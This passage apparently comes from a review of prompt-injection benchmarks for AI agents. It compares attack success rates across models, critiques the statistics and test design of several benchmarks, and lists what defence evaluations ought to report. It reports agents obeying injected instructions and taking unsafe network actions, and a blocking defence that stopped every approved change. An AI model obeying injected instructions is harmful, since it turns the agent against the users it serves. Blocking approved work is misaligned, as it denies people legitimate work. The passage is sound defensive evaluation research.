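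In one study, between 82% and 100% of attacks succeeded against nine open-weight models. Llama 3 8B obeyed every injection in that study, whereas Llama 3.1 8B obeyed 27.1% in the same environment in Wang and colleagues' tests of Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning. The models and injections differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the studies may also count success differently. Zhu and colleagues report that prompt sandwiching made Qwen3-14B more vulnerable, but the increase was about one percentage point, or six of 576 related cases, which is too small to show that the defence did harm.

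NetInjectBench tests only three small models on single-step tasks, but it includes a useful control. In ten scenarios, the agent should make a risky change to the network because the company's records show that someone has approved it. Blocking the tool for such changes reduced unsafe actions in attacked cases from 82.5% to 5.0%, but it also stopped every approved change. A gate that checked the approval records allowed every approved change and no unsafe actions.

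Shayoni and colleagues report Wilson intervals and McNemar's tests, which AgentDyn's tables lack. For the gate, they report zero unsafe actions in 240 attacked cases, with an upper limit of 1.58%. Those cases are 80 scenarios, each run on three models, and 80 independent cases would give an upper limit of about 4.6%. The zero is also almost inevitable, because no attacker in the test can alter the approval records that the gate checks. The perfect score on approved changes is more uncertain, because it comes from ten scenarios and is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

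A test can be weak even when its environment is realistic. *AgentCanary* (2026) runs agents in real executable environments, but its tests of indirect injection use three attack templates, all familiar from earlier benchmarks.

Formal standards are at an early stage. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes 55 measures of agent security. It is a draft that staff of the telecoms company China Mobile submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and it has no official standing. Every measure is the share of test cases passed, with late responses counted as failures. Unlike AgentDyn, the draft tests whether an agent asks for permission before medium-risk actions and hands high-risk ones to the user. But none of the 55 measures the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes, so an agent could score well on injection while being of little use.

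### What an evaluation should report

Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that benchmarks preserve the data a task needs, check whether the agent achieved the user's goal, report all three standard percentages and include adaptive attacks. A claim that a defence is ready for a particular deployment needs more than this. A study making such a claim should report:

- the exact versions of the model, defence and benchmark, the full system message, and the date of the tests;
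- benign utility, utility under attack and attack success for the same agent with and without the defence, from new runs of both, with a statement of whether utility under attack includes runs in which the attacker also succeeded;
- the number of distinct user tasks and attacker goals, results for each task, several runs of each, and intervals that allow for related cases (a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed needs about 300 independent cases without a success);
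- separate results for replanning tasks, tasks with helpful instructions, and long tasks, with an estimate of how common each is in the intended use;
- the share of legitimate content and actions that the defence blocks, measured on a sample from the intended use, including risky actions that someone has properly approved;
- results for both a stock injection and an adaptive attacker, with what that attacker knew and observed, how many attempts it had, and whether one success was enough to count a case as broken;
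- evidence that the agent could still complete each attacked task if it ignored the injection, and that the checks examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote;
- whether the agent could ask the user for help, how often it did, and how the real or simulated user decided what to approve;
- the added tokens, money and seconds per task, and the hours that people spent writing policies and labels;
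- any part the testers had in building the defence or the benchmark, and at least one result from a group that had no part in either.
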